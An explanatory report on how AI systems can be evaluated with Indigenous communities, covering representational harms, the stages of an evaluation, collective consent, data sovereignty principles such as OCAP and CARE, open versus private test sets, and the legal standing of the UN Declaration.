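# Evaluating AI systems with Indigenous communities: methods, authority and costs

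## What does it mean to evaluate an AI system with an Indigenous community?

An evaluation of an AI system is any procedure for judging how well or how safely it behaves, from automatic tests to human review. AI systems now answer questions about Indigenous peoples, translate their languages, generate pictures of them and inform decisions about their health and their children. Outsiders write most of the tests for these systems. Evaluating a system with an Indigenous community means giving the people it describes or affects a part in the evaluation, which can range from an afternoon's conversation to full control.

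A test can miss the offence an AI system's output causes, as a school exercise from Hawaiʻi shows. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a maths puzzle for fifth-grade pupils in Honolulu that the research team obtained from a commercial chatbot in March 2025. Malia picks four more pineapples than Leilani, Leilani picks twice as many as Kai, they pick 28 altogether, and the pupil must work out how many each child picked. The team showed the puzzle to 22 public school educators on the island of Oʻahu. Most found it offensive, given the role of pineapple plantations in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, though some in one workshop saw no bias in it.

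The puzzle also has an ordinary defect, since its numbers give Kai 4.8 pineapples. An automatic arithmetic check would catch that but would not flag the choice of pineapples. A toxicity scorer, a program that rates text for abusive language, would probably flag nothing. Such tools under-flag coded expressions, according to *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), and the puzzle contains no hostile words, coded or otherwise. Zhao and colleagues ran neither test, so these are predictions from how the tests work. The complaint was about a history that the puzzle never mentions, and a test can detect that problem only if someone who knows the history has built it into the test. Hawaiian educators in *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025) describe similar trouble with chatbots, including stock phrases about a "lush tropical paradise" and flattering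 accounts of colonisation.

### How AI affects Indigenous peoples

The pineapple puzzle is a case of representational harm, which comes from how a group is portrayed or left out. Other harms are more direct, such as being denied a job, a loan or a service. The broadest survey, *Indigenous peoples and artificial intelligence* (Perera, Vidanaarachchi and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, 2025), sorts the academic literature into four overlapping categories. Two cover ways AI can help promote Indigenous knowledge systems, one covers the dangers of AI for Indigenous peoples, and one covers what Indigenous knowledge could contribute to the design of AI.

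*AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) is a plainer account, by several of the same researchers, of the review of 53 studies published between 2012 and 2023. It describes a prototype app from Curtin University that identifies wildflowers and plays their names in Noongar, a language of Western Australia. In California, researchers and the Amah Mutsun Tribal Band use machine learning to map plants that matter to the tribe's cultural revival. Aboriginal medical clinics in Western Australia are trialling AI-assisted screening for diabetic eye disease. But a child protection algorithm in Aotearoa New Zealand referred Māori children to the authorities at rates far higher than actual case numbers justified. An eye-screening tool in Australia, trained only on data from Chinese clinics, produced many false positives among Aboriginal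 patients, probably because it failed to allow for natural variation in retinal pigmentation.

The eye-screening failure and the pineapple puzzle call for different remedies. Any competent tester could have found the eye-screening failure by running the tool on enough Aboriginal patients and counting the errors, because everyone agrees on what a wrong diagnosis is. Getting those patients' data properly is a separate problem. Testing more puzzles would not have exposed the flaw in the pineapple puzzle without someone who could say what was wrong with it.

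The Melbourne review identifies kinds of benefit and harm but is a poor guide to how often they occur now. Its search ended in January 2023, weeks after the public release of ChatGPT, so its evidence largely predates current models. Because it reviews publications, it also reflects what academics chose to study and contains little about systems that communities encountered but never wrote about.

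### Why a people differs from a demographic group

No UN body has adopted an official definition of "indigenous". The UN factsheet *Who are indigenous peoples?* gives working criteria, starting with self-identification and acceptance by the community. The other criteria are continuity with societies that existed before colonisation or settlement, strong links to a territory, distinct institutions, language and beliefs, and a non-dominant position in the wider society. Indigenous peoples include the Inuit, the Māori, the Saami and the Maya. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) puts the number of Indigenous people at around 476 million.

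An Indigenous people has councils, elders, assemblies or governments that make decisions in its name. A researcher can survey its members, but the average of their answers is no substitute for those decisions. This distinguishes an Indigenous people from a demographic group such as left-handers, who share a trait but have nobody to decide on their behalf. To report what left-handers think, a researcher can only sample them and average their answers.

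The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007) describes this in terms of self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status and pursue its own economic, social and cultural development. Under articles that follow from that right, Indigenous peoples may keep their own political and legal institutions, decide who their members are, and choose their representatives by their own procedures. Two more articles bear closely on AI. One says that education and public information should appropriately reflect the dignity and diversity of Indigenous cultures, which is roughly what the Oʻahu educators found lacking in the puzzle. The other gives Indigenous peoples control over their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and designs. The Declaration is a General Assembly resolution addressed mainly to states, so whether and how it applies to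 a software company is a separate question.

AI researchers tend to use countries as stand-ins for cultures. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* finds that most of the literature equates the two, which favours whichever values dominate in a country. Results reported by country also don't show the Saami separately, because their homeland crosses several national borders.

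Finding the right institution can be hard. The Government of Canada's research ethics policy, *TCPS 2 (2022)*, distinguishes territorial communities, such as First Nations members living on reserve lands, from organisational ones, such as a friendship centre for Indigenous people in a city. Both have defined members and designated leaders. The policy also recognises looser "communities of interest", such as a group formed to conserve a language, whose boundaries and leadership may shift. An evaluator who writes that "the community" approved a test should say which kind of community it was.

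### The six stages of an evaluation

An evaluation is a series of decisions, and a community may have a say in only some of them.

Someone, usually a developer or an academic but sometimes a government, first **chooses the harm to look for**. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, in *Inspect India Evals* (2026), objects that common benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) are almost exclusively English- and Western-centric, and offers six of its own. That moves the choice from American laboratories to a ministry in Delhi, but not to any of the country's Adivasi peoples. The choice also restricts much of what comes later. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, point out that many tests of image generators measure diversity by skin tone, although people in many cultures don't tell social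 groups apart that way.

Then someone must **write the test items**. Researchers often translate or adapt an existing set, as the Indian ministry did with an American test of social bias. Qadri and colleagues instead had participants write the prompts themselves. Their study involved 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka and was not an Indigenous study. One participant asked for Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. The form of the items also matters. *TALES* (2025), a study with participants from across India, found a gap between the cultural knowledge models show when questioned directly and their use of it in stories. A chatbot might well pass a quiz on the history of Hawaiian plantations and still write a story in which children pick pineapples.

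The next decision is whom to **recruit as judges**. They are usually crowdworkers, who are paid by the task through an online platform and may have no experience of the culture. Increasingly, the judge is another AI model ("model as judge"), as in the Indian ministry's test of cultural knowledge. Recruiting from the community is better, but members differ in what they know and in their standing. On Oʻahu, for example, the verdict on the pineapples depended partly on who was in the room. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a South Asian study of image generators, warns against treating community knowledge as a fixed commodity that people simply have, and against overlooking differences of power within a community.

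Researchers normally score outputs by fixing a scale, collecting ratings and averaging them. Qadri and colleagues object that this presumes a single correct answer. They asked participants whether each image was a good representation of their culture and deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined, so that the group could argue about both. This makes the results hard to compare across models or repeat the following year.

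Researchers also decide when and how to **publish**. Guidance for research in Indigenous communities gives the community a larger role in this decision than AI research does. Huron Research's *An Introduction to Ethical Research Involving Indigenous Communities* (2024) says that communities should learn the results before publication and decide how best to present them. It also says that replacing names with codes often fails to hide who said what in a small community, because everyone knows everyone. Publishing the test items from an AI evaluation carries another risk, because developers can then train on them.

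The final decision is whether to **act on the result**, and the company that owns the model nearly always makes it alone. Zhao and colleagues point out that after an audit, a systematic search for harmful behaviour, the provider chooses whether to fix what the auditors find, and the auditors may never learn whether their work did any good.

### Consultation, co-design and Indigenous leadership

Three arrangements give a community some part in these decisions. In consultation, outsiders ask for the community's views but make the decisions themselves. In co-design, outsiders and community members build the test together and share decisions, and a careful report will state to what degree. In an Indigenous-led evaluation, Indigenous people or institutions set up and control the work, including its aims, methods and uses. The table shows what each arrangement would change in its pure form, though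 real projects mix them.

| Stage | Usual practice | Consultation | Co-design | Indigenous-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm | Developer, academic or state chooses | Community comments on a draft | Both agree a list | Community chooses, or decides against a test |
| Write test items | Researchers write or translate | Members check the items | Both write them | Community writes them and keeps back what it wishes |
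| Recruit judges | Researchers hire crowdworkers or use a model | Researchers invite some members | Both agree who is qualified | Community names judges under its own rules |
| Score | Researchers set the scale | Members rate on that scale | Both set the scale and read the results | Community decides what counts as acceptable, with or without numbers |
| Publish | Researchers decide | Members may see results early | Both approve the text | Community approves, restricts or withholds |
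| Act on the result | Model's owner decides | Model's owner decides | Owner decides, unless an agreement binds it | Community decides on its own use; owner still decides on the model |

The bottom row hardly changes from left to right. A community can run a faultless evaluation of somebody else's chatbot and end up with only a report. It gains power over the system only if it owns the system, has a contract with the owner, or can keep the system out of its schools and clinics.

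Terms such as "Indigenous-led" and "consultation" are used inconsistently and can make a project sound better than it is. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026), in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, count a project as Indigenous-led if Indigenous actors "play key roles" in designing, governing, appropriating or contesting AI according to collective priorities. This is a looser standard than Indigenous control, and it includes projects that run on infrastructure owned by others. "Consultation" has a stricter meaning in human rights writing, and much of what AI developers call consultation would not meet it. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples says in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) that consultation should be a negotiation aimed at consent, in which the people consulted can influence the outcome and propose a different plan.

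*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives the history behind this suspicion. In the 1920s British colonial administrators governed through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' participation. Decades later Sherry Arnstein drew a "ladder of participation" from extractive to empowering. She argued that participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit. Birhane and colleagues see the same risk in AI and call it "participation-washing". Readers can apply Arnstein's test to each stage in the table by asking whether the community could have refused and had its refusal honoured.

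The most detailed models of Indigenous control come from evaluating social programmes, not AI. *Approaches to Indigenous M&E*, guidance on monitoring and evaluation from the Australian Indigenous Governance Institute (AIGI), says that Indigenous groups should approve the design, the data collection tools, the interpretation and the final report. One of its examples is Stronger Communities for Children, an Australian programme in which a local board picked its own indicators of change, learned to combine surveys, interviews and community observation, and judged whether services were working. The design still had to balance local priorities against the funder's requirements. In the United States, *Engaging Indigenous Populations in Evaluation through Indigenous Methodologies* (Gordon, Ayoub and colleagues, 2024) advises evaluators to identify who can approve a project on a Tribal Nation's behalf.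 It also says that the Nation should own the resulting data, which the CARE principles for Indigenous data also demand.

### Individual and collective consent

Free, prior and informed consent is the standard by which a people, through its own institutions, agrees to or refuses something that will affect it. According to the Expert Mechanism, "free" means that there is no coercion or manipulation, and that the people chooses its own representatives, helps design the process and need not feel compelled to continue. "Prior" means that the people is involved while a project is still an idea, with enough time to decide in its own way. "Informed" means that it has accurate information, in a language people understand, about the project's purpose, size, reversibility and possible harms. For an AI evaluation, this would presumably include who will keep the test items, whether anyone may train a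 model on them, and what the developer has promised to do with the results. The Expert Mechanism also describes consent as a process that continues throughout a project, so approval to test one version of a model may not cover the next.

University ethics boards mostly deal with individual consent forms. Suppose twenty speakers of an Indigenous language each sign one and rate a chatbot's retellings of their people's creation stories. They have each agreed to give their time and opinions, but none of them can agree on the people's behalf to the stories becoming a public benchmark. The Expert Mechanism states explicitly that individual members cannot hold or exercise this kind of consent, because it protects collective rights.

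Canada's policy asks for both community engagement and individual consent. Researchers must seek engagement with the community when they recruit people for being Indigenous, when they ask about cultural heritage or traditional knowledge, or when their interpretation of results will refer to Indigenous peoples, language, history or culture. Many AI evaluations would meet at least one of these conditions. Under JIBC's *Research with First Nations, Inuit & Métis Peoples of Canada*, guidance based on the policy, projects on lands under Indigenous jurisdiction are reviewed by any responsible community body that the Indigenous authority recognises before researchers approach individuals. People can still decline to take part after a council approves a project, and their individual consent does not replace the council's approval. The policy lets an ethics board accept individual consent alone if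 participants do not identify with a community or the work does not affect a community's welfare.

It is debatable how far collective consent should apply to AI testing. The standard grew out of disputes over land and resources. It extends readily to an evaluation that uses songs, stories or recordings, since the Declaration provides for redress when others take cultural property without consent. The case for requiring consent is weaker when a company tests its own chatbot with prompts its staff wrote, because the company takes nothing from anyone. However, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization defines the principle as covering organisations of all kinds and any project that may affect Indigenous peoples (FAO, 2020). Publishing a score that rates a model as safe for Māori or Inuit users would seem to be such a project.

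### Community-based participatory research

These demands respond to a long history of research that took from communities and gave little back. The Canadian policy lists abuses: researchers misappropriated sacred songs, stories and artefacts, dismissed Indigenous knowledge as primitive or superstitious, broke community norms on handling human tissue, kept data and benefits to themselves, and spread information that stigmatised whole communities. Linda Tuhiwai Smith, whose work on decolonising research methods is Sapignoli and Hudson's starting point, asks who produces knowledge and for whose benefit. An AI evaluation can repeat most of these abuses. Evaluators may collect stories as test material, let a majority of crowdworkers overrule elders, and improve a product for a company in which the community has no stake.

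One approach is community-based participatory research, in which community members help choose the question, gather and interpret the evidence, and use the findings. Researchers build a relationship with the community before the study and maintain it afterwards. Gordon and colleagues add that the work should increase the community's capacity and respect "cultural rigor". They use this term to mean that local ways of gathering knowledge, such as a talking circle in place of a focus group, do not need validation by Western science.

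The approach improves how research is conducted but doesn't determine who controls it. In keeping with this approach, Zhao and colleagues worked with schools that team members had known for years and included two Native Hawaiian co-authors. However, researchers from outside the culture ran the workshops and coded the transcripts. A university may also still hold the grant, employ the staff and own the recordings. For an AI evaluation, readers can often learn more about a community's authority from the written agreement on these points than from the word "participatory" in the title.

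## What do data sovereignty principles require of an AI evaluation?

Any written agreement for an AI evaluation has to settle who controls the data. Indigenous organisations have worked on that problem since at least the 1990s. Their answer is Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to control data about their people, knowledge, lands and resources, wherever it is held. The main statements of this right come from Canada, Aotearoa New Zealand and Australia, and from an international alliance that built on all three. They all predate current chatbots, so applying them to a chatbot evaluation takes some interpretation.

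### The four main statements

In 1998 the committee steering a health survey of First Nations and Inuit in Canada agreed on ownership, control and access as principles for handling information. Its members soon added possession, which gave the acronym OCAP. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, in *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, explains that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns their personal information. Control covers every stage of research, including planning and review. Access means that First Nations can obtain data about themselves no matter who holds it, and can decide who else may see it. Possession is physical control of the data, which lets a community enforce its ownership.

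The Centre traces OCAP partly to research that went badly, including a 1990s diabetes study of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona, in which researchers used blood samples for other studies that tribal members said they had never agreed to. The Centre later registered OCAP as a trademark because academics and others were misrepresenting it. It insists that the principles are for First Nations, not Indigenous peoples generally. The Métis, another Indigenous people in Canada, have their own principles, which *Promoting self-determined Indigenous data governance in Canada* (2026) sets out.

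*Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), from the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga, sets out six principles: authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. Under these principles, organisations should store Māori data in Aotearoa New Zealand whenever possible and record where the data came from and why it was collected. Free, prior and informed consent should underpin the collection and use of all data from or about Māori, and vaguer consent requires stronger governance. Māori decide which data are *tapu* (restricted) and which are *noa* (open).

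In June 2018, more than 40 Indigenous delegates met in Canberra, Australia, and endorsed the *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Communique* (Maiam nayri Wingara and the Australian Indigenous Governance Institute, 2018). They claimed five rights: control of the whole data system, data broken down to community level, data that help people govern themselves, data structures that are accountable to Indigenous peoples, and protection of individual and collective interests. Communities may also decline to join any data process that conflicts with these rights.

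The CARE principles are the international statement of Indigenous data sovereignty. Indigenous researchers and their allies drafted them at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous data specialists, published them in 2019. *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2022) contains the full text. Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the data and share fairly in any value others create from it. Authority to control covers consent, the right to usable data, and the right to set rules for access. It also covers how data represents a people, which is close to what many cultural evaluations try to measure. Responsibility requires those who work with the data to invest in the skills and languages of the people concerned, and to show openly how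 they have used the data to support them. Ethics puts Indigenous wellbeing first throughout the data's life, and the people concerned judge what counts as a harm.

All four statements treat data as held collectively by a people, and all give that people authority over it from collection through to reuse. They differ most on physical control. CARE has no rule about where data must be stored, so a university abroad could keep a community's test items on its own server and still satisfy CARE if the community governed them. That arrangement would be hard to reconcile with OCAP's principle of possession, and Te Mana Raraunga would accept it only if storage in the country were impossible. Te Mana Raraunga is also unusually direct in saying that collective Māori rights will sometimes prevail over individual ones.

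A project that falls under two of these statements should start with the local one. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) describes CARE as a minimum standard and gives priority to a people's own framework where one exists. An evaluator working with Māori speakers in Auckland should therefore start with the Māori principles. A paper that cites only CARE has probably skipped the local framework. *Open science in Sámi research* describes a network formed in the Saami homeland in 2021 to adapt CARE to local conditions.

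### CARE and open data

CARE was partly a response to FAIR, a set of principles that scientists published in 2016 so that research data would outlast the project that produced them. FAIR data are findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In practice, a FAIR dataset has a catalogue entry, a permanent identifier, a stated way of getting access, a standard format and enough documentation for a stranger to use it. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance objects in its *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* that such principles promote sharing while ignoring history and differences in power.

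The CARE and FAIR principles are compatible. *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* (Carroll, Herczog and colleagues, 2021) points out that a closed dataset can be FAIR, because FAIR removes technical barriers, whereas openness is a matter of legal rights. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that the conditions of access only have to be clear. A secret test set could meet this standard with a public catalogue entry that gives its title, its governing body and how to apply for access.

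One researcher with a checklist can check a dataset against FAIR alone, but checking it against CARE requires talking to the people concerned. In 2021, Carroll, Herczog and colleagues said that no process existed for assessing whether a project met CARE. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance has since pointed to a CARE Data Maturity Model, a framework for putting the principles into practice. Still, a reader cannot confirm from the files alone that a benchmark follows CARE, and would also need to know which Indigenous body approved it and what that body could have refused.

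### Which parts of an evaluation count as Indigenous data?

An evaluation produces questions, reference answers, ratings, recordings of people explaining their ratings, model outputs, and sometimes a rubric or automatic scorer built from all of these. *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Roberts and Montoya, 2023) applied the CARE principles to gathering data for AI. The definitions in the four statements are broad enough to cover testing as well.

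A test of restricted knowledge has to contain that knowledge, unless the scorers are people who already have it and can judge replies from memory. A prompt about a ceremony may disclose little, but the correct answer describes the ceremony. Without such scorers, test writers have to record that answer so that it can be compared with the model's reply.

Indigenous data sovereignty principles can apply to ratings. Te Mana Raraunga defines Māori data as information about *or from* Māori people, which, read literally, includes any score a Māori rater gives, whatever the subject. The Australian definition is narrower, covering information that is about Indigenous peoples and may affect them. It would include a score for a chatbot's account of Aboriginal history but not one for its French grammar. Ratings also have commercial value, since developers use them to train models. It is unclear who has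 authority over ratings when evaluators recruit individuals online. Carroll and colleagues report that about 78 per cent of people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native live off tribal lands, and they treat a tribe's authority over data collected there as an open question.

Recorded explanations are probably the most sensitive material in an evaluation, although evaluators tend to file them as supporting notes. An elder who explains what is wrong with a chatbot's version of a story will often tell the correct version, in a recognisable voice, and may name relatives.

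The Australian definition covers information about Indigenous peoples in any format and makes no exception for errors, so it appears to cover a model's false outputs about them, even though most people think of outputs as the company's. A paper that reprints an invented "legend" as an example of a bad answer puts the legend back on the web, where another company can collect it. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *Indigenous Peoples’ Rights in Data* (2023) includes a right to reclaim "data labels, and data outputs" that reflect a people's identity and culture. The phrase may refer to catalogue categories and statistics, but engineers use the same words for human ratings and model responses. Companies would be unlikely to accept such a claim over everything their chatbots write, but they might more readily accept it for the outputs collected in one test.

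A company could keep using a rubric or scoring model built from the members' judgements long after they have left the project. The Alliance's list includes fair sharing of the benefits from "derivatives of data", which would cover both. In New Zealand, Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023) extends the Māori data principles to algorithms, which include scoring models. An agreement that covers "the data" but not what is built from it would leave out the part of the evaluation that a developer is most likely to want.

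### Open tests and private tests

Publishing a test lets others look for mistakes in the items, repeat the scoring, try the test on new models and adapt it for their own purposes. It also makes it harder for a company to dismiss a bad result. Researchers who agree to keep data private can meet resistance from their own institutions. Carroll and colleagues report that journal editors have asked investigators to deposit data from Indigenous communities in US federal databases, even when the investigators had agreed with the tribe not to share it. AI conferences and journals that expect authors to release their benchmarks create the same pressure.

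But publishing a test discloses whatever knowledge it contains, and the test can also end up in training data, because developers collect text from the web in bulk. A model trained on the questions and answers may reproduce them, which raises its score without making it any better at the subject. An open test therefore becomes less informative over time, so scientists also lose something by publishing. Some benchmark writers add a unique string of characters to their files so that developers can filter them out, but this works only if developers look for the string.

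A private test set limits what becomes public to the scores, the method and a few sample items. Outsiders then have to trust that the hidden items are sound. Testing a commercial chatbot also sends the hidden items to the company's servers. A contract can forbid the company to keep them or train on them, but a community has no easy way to check. The community can keep the reference answers to itself if the scoring happens on its own systems.

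Running the model on a computer that the community controls gives stronger protection, and it matches OCAP's principle of possession and the Māori preference for storing data in New Zealand. It requires suitable hardware and someone to maintain it. It also limits the evaluation to models that can be downloaded, whereas most chatbots that pupils and patients use run on company servers. This suggests using stories the community has already published to test any chatbot, with permission, and using more sensitive material only with models that run locally.

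Auditors could check results from hidden test items by applying for access to them. The First Nations Information Governance Centre already runs a data centre through which researchers can apply to use unpublished, record-level survey data. A similar body could let an approved auditor read the hidden items on its premises, repeat the scoring and take away only the results. However, handling applications takes staff time. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023) says the organisation has a small team, cannot respond to every request, and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those supporting them.

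Withholding all the data also has drawbacks. Carroll, Herczog and colleagues regret the misuse of Indigenous data, but find it just as regrettable when people leave such data out because of uncertainty, since the resulting systems are biased. If developers never see examples of what a model gets wrong about a people, the errors will probably persist.

Many tribes also review findings before publication. This could let a community suppress true but unwelcome results, which is a reasonable worry in health research, where the findings are about the community itself. The worry is weaker in an AI evaluation because the embarrassing findings are usually about a company's product.

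### A worked example: 300 questions about a community's stories

In a hypothetical example, a university team wants to know how well AI models handle the stories of a community of 3,000 people. The community has an elected council, and its elders decide who may tell which stories. The test has 300 items, each a prompt with a reference answer. The team plans to run it on four models, two that run only on company servers and two that anyone can download.

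Consent falls under the principle of authority to control. The council consents on the community's behalf, and each person who will write or rate items also consents individually. The elders remove some stories from the draft. Of the 300 items that remain, 60 come from school readers the community has published and 240 from stories told only within the community. The agreement covers the items, ratings and recordings. It allows them to be used only to help the council decide whether the local school should adopt a chatbot, forbids training AI systems on them, and expires after two years. The council keeps the master copy.

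Because of the split, the two commercial chatbots get only the 60 published items, while the two local models get all 300. This produces 720 outputs, and three members rate each one, for 2,160 ratings. A fair comparison of all four models can use only the 60 published items, so the council learns less about the commercial chatbots than it would from an unrestricted test.

Under the principle of responsibility, the team writes the items in the community's language as well as English, and trains and pays two residents to run the test. It also reports to the council every six months on who has used the data and for what. The text of CARE calls for openly available evidence, so a promise of respect would not be enough.

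Collective benefit depends on what the community does with the findings. The council sees them first and uses them to make its decision about the school. If a developer later pays to have a new model tested, the community receives part of the fee. A journal article that advanced the researchers' careers without changing anything locally would not meet this principle.

The Ethics principle in CARE leaves the assessment of harm to the people concerned, and this affects how the team counts errors. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of the items right, but most of its mistakes attribute one family's story to another. The raters may consider that worse than a much larger number of wrong dates, so the team reports the two kinds of error separately instead of publishing the average. It also writes down the conditions on any future use and attaches them to the files.

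A council may decide after two years not to renew an evaluation agreement and ask for all its data back. The CARE principles cover future use and future harm but have no clause on deletion. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's list of rights, however, includes being able to request erasure, some tribal laws require researchers to return all data at the end of a study, and Brown and colleagues describe a data life cycle that ends in return or destruction. Evaluators should return the data before destroying their copies, or the community may lose its own record of what its elders said.

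By then the 60 published items have been on the project's website for a year, with the council's permission, and a company has collected them and trained a new model on them.

| Where the material is | What deletion can achieve | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| University computers and backups | The team returns the files and erases its copies | What the researchers remember or have published |
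| Chatbot companies' logs | The companies erase the stored prompts, if a contract obliges them | Any training they did before the request |
| The project's website | The team takes the items down | Copies that other people made |
| A scoring model built from the ratings | The holder deletes it | Scores it has already produced, and copies already shared |
| The company's newly trained model | The company leaves the items out of future training | What the model has already learned |

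The last row is the hardest. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model in response to all its text at once, so there is no separate file for a particular story that an engineer could delete. The company could train a replacement from scratch without the 60 items, but few would pay to do that for so little text. Unlearning methods alter an existing model so that it stops reproducing certain material. They are cheaper but less reliable, and researchers have often recovered the material they were supposed to remove. If the company has released the model for download, it cannot recall the copies. The council's most effective decision was therefore its initial one to keep 240 items off company servers and the web.

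Deletion would also prevent anyone from checking the team's published results. The council could avoid this by keeping a sealed copy and letting an auditor examine it on request.

### Licences, labels and expiring consent

These principles have little legal force of their own. The First Nations Information Governance Centre says that Western law has no concept of a community's rights in its information. Te Kotahi Research Institute (2024), a Māori research centre at the University of Waikato, notes that the UN Declaration creates no direct means of enforcement. Communities have therefore turned to practical instruments such as ordinary contracts. The *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template* from the Far North District Council, a local authority in New Zealand, protects maps and cultural knowledge on terms that Māori define. An evaluator could fairly easily adapt this template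 to cover test items, but the agreement would bind only those who signed it.

The Kaitiakitanga licence, from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that builds language technology, extends the idea to people who want to use a community's tools or data. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and Te Hiku Media remains the guardian of each tool. According to its *Kaitiakitanga License*, the organisation did not simply make its work open because most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from public data, so opening it would mainly help others and amount to a further, digital colonisation. The version for its speech-processing service forbids surveillance, tracking and building Māori corpora (large collections of language data), according to Kukutai (2024). An outside researcher who used the service to transcribe recordings for a new Māori benchmark would probably breach the ban on building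 corpora.

Te Hiku Media calls its licence a living licence and expects to revise it. This suits an organisation working out new rules but leaves users less certain of their position. The greater weakness is that a company can collect text from the web without reading or accepting a licence. Te Hiku Media would then have to discover the use, prove it and find a court willing to act.

Traditional Knowledge labels are digital tags that a community attaches to material in an archive or database. The community can use them to correct the record of where a song or photograph came from, identify who has authority over it and state the conditions for sharing it. Institutions including the Library of Congress use them. A label on a test item might show that a story should be told only in winter. Carroll, Herczog and colleagues describe the labels as "extra-legal", so they inform users but can't stop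 anyone who chooses to ignore them. The labels are stored in the metadata, the descriptive information kept with a file, so a program that copies only the text will omit them.

The newest instrument is a technical standard for recording the provenance of Indigenous data, meaning its origin and the history of its use. IEEE (2025), the international engineering body, approved the *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* on 10 September 2025, published it on 14 November and lists it as active. It is free to download (Local Contexts, *First global standard on Indigenous Peoples' data*). The standard sets out which details to record and how to embed them digitally. It covers historical collections as well as new data (Global Indigenous Data Alliance, *IEEE Provenance*). In the invented test, each item would carry a record of its source, the people it belongs to and the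 uses they have agreed to.

Provenance records are necessary because organisations cannot return or delete data they cannot find. Brown and colleagues say that New Zealand's universities have no means of tracking Māori research data and do not know how much they hold. However, organisations may ignore the recommended practice unless a law, funder or contract requires them to follow it. A full provenance record also shows only where data came from and does not give anyone permission to use it, so a company could document a community's stories perfectly and still train a model on them without permission.

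*Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique* (Barrowcliffe, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that consent to use Indigenous data in AI should cover only a purpose specified in advance, and should lapse after a set period unless the people concerned actively renew it. The statement came out of a January 2025 meeting at Macquarie University in Sydney, where more than forty Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander researchers, practitioners, community members and allies discussed what AI should look like in ten years. Under most research agreements, a community that wants to end the use of its data has to notice a problem and object. The proposal would instead require the evaluator to ask for renewal, and to stop using the data if there is no reply.

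The communique describes a hoped-for future and is not binding. It does not specify how long consent should last, which matters because models change every few months, while elders may not want to consider the same request twice a year. Expiry works well for a test set on a community's own server, where someone can switch off access when consent ends. It works badly for a model that has already trained on the data, because the model can stay in use after consent ends. An agreement that allows any training would have to specify what happens to the trained model on the expiry date, and the only way to fully respect the expiry is for the developer to withdraw the model.

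## Do laws and institutions give communities a say?

An agreement that consent will expire binds a developer only if the developer signs it or a law requires it, and few laws do. In Canada, Australia, Aotearoa New Zealand and the United States, duties to involve Indigenous peoples fall mainly on governments. Research rules extend some of these duties to universities. Neither set of duties usually covers a company that tests its own chatbot with its own money. Privacy and copyright law still apply, but they mostly protect individuals and identifiable authors, not a people's shared stories.

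Unlike guidance, a binding duty has legal or financial consequences for those who ignore it. A Canadian court can overturn a government decision if officials failed to consult Indigenous communities, and a research funder can withhold money from a university that does not comply. A company that ignores a UN recommendation risks little more than bad publicity.

### What the UN Declaration requires

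The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples deals with consent mainly in article 19. Before a state adopts a law or administrative measure that may affect Indigenous peoples, it must consult them in good faith, through their own institutions, "in order to obtain" their free, prior and informed consent. Article 32 uses similar wording for projects affecting their lands, such as a data centre. Article 18 gives them the right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, and article 31 covers control of their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. A right to control data is at most implicit in the text, as the UN's Expert Mechanism (EMRIP) acknowledges in *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data, including with regard to data collection* (2025).

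The General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 2007 by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. The Declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, so voting for it or endorsing it does not make it legally binding. It can still affect the law, because some of its articles restate duties that states already have under human rights treaties, courts can use it to interpret statutes, and a parliament can write it into national law. The main treaty on the subject, the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, binds only the two dozen or so states that have ratified it, and the four that voted against the Declaration are not among them.

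People have long disagreed over whether the phrase "in order to obtain" makes consent a veto. On one reading, a government must sincerely seek agreement but may go ahead without it. The United States took this position when it endorsed the Declaration in 2010, saying that consent called for meaningful consultation with tribal leaders but not necessarily their agreement. Others argue that a people who cannot say no have not been asked for consent. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025), which advises the UN's Economic and Social Council, takes this side in its recommendations on critical minerals, which describe consent as including the option to reject. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples, proposed a middle position in 2009. He rejected a general veto but argued that the more directly a measure affects a people's life or territory, the stronger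 the presumption that it should not proceed without their agreement.

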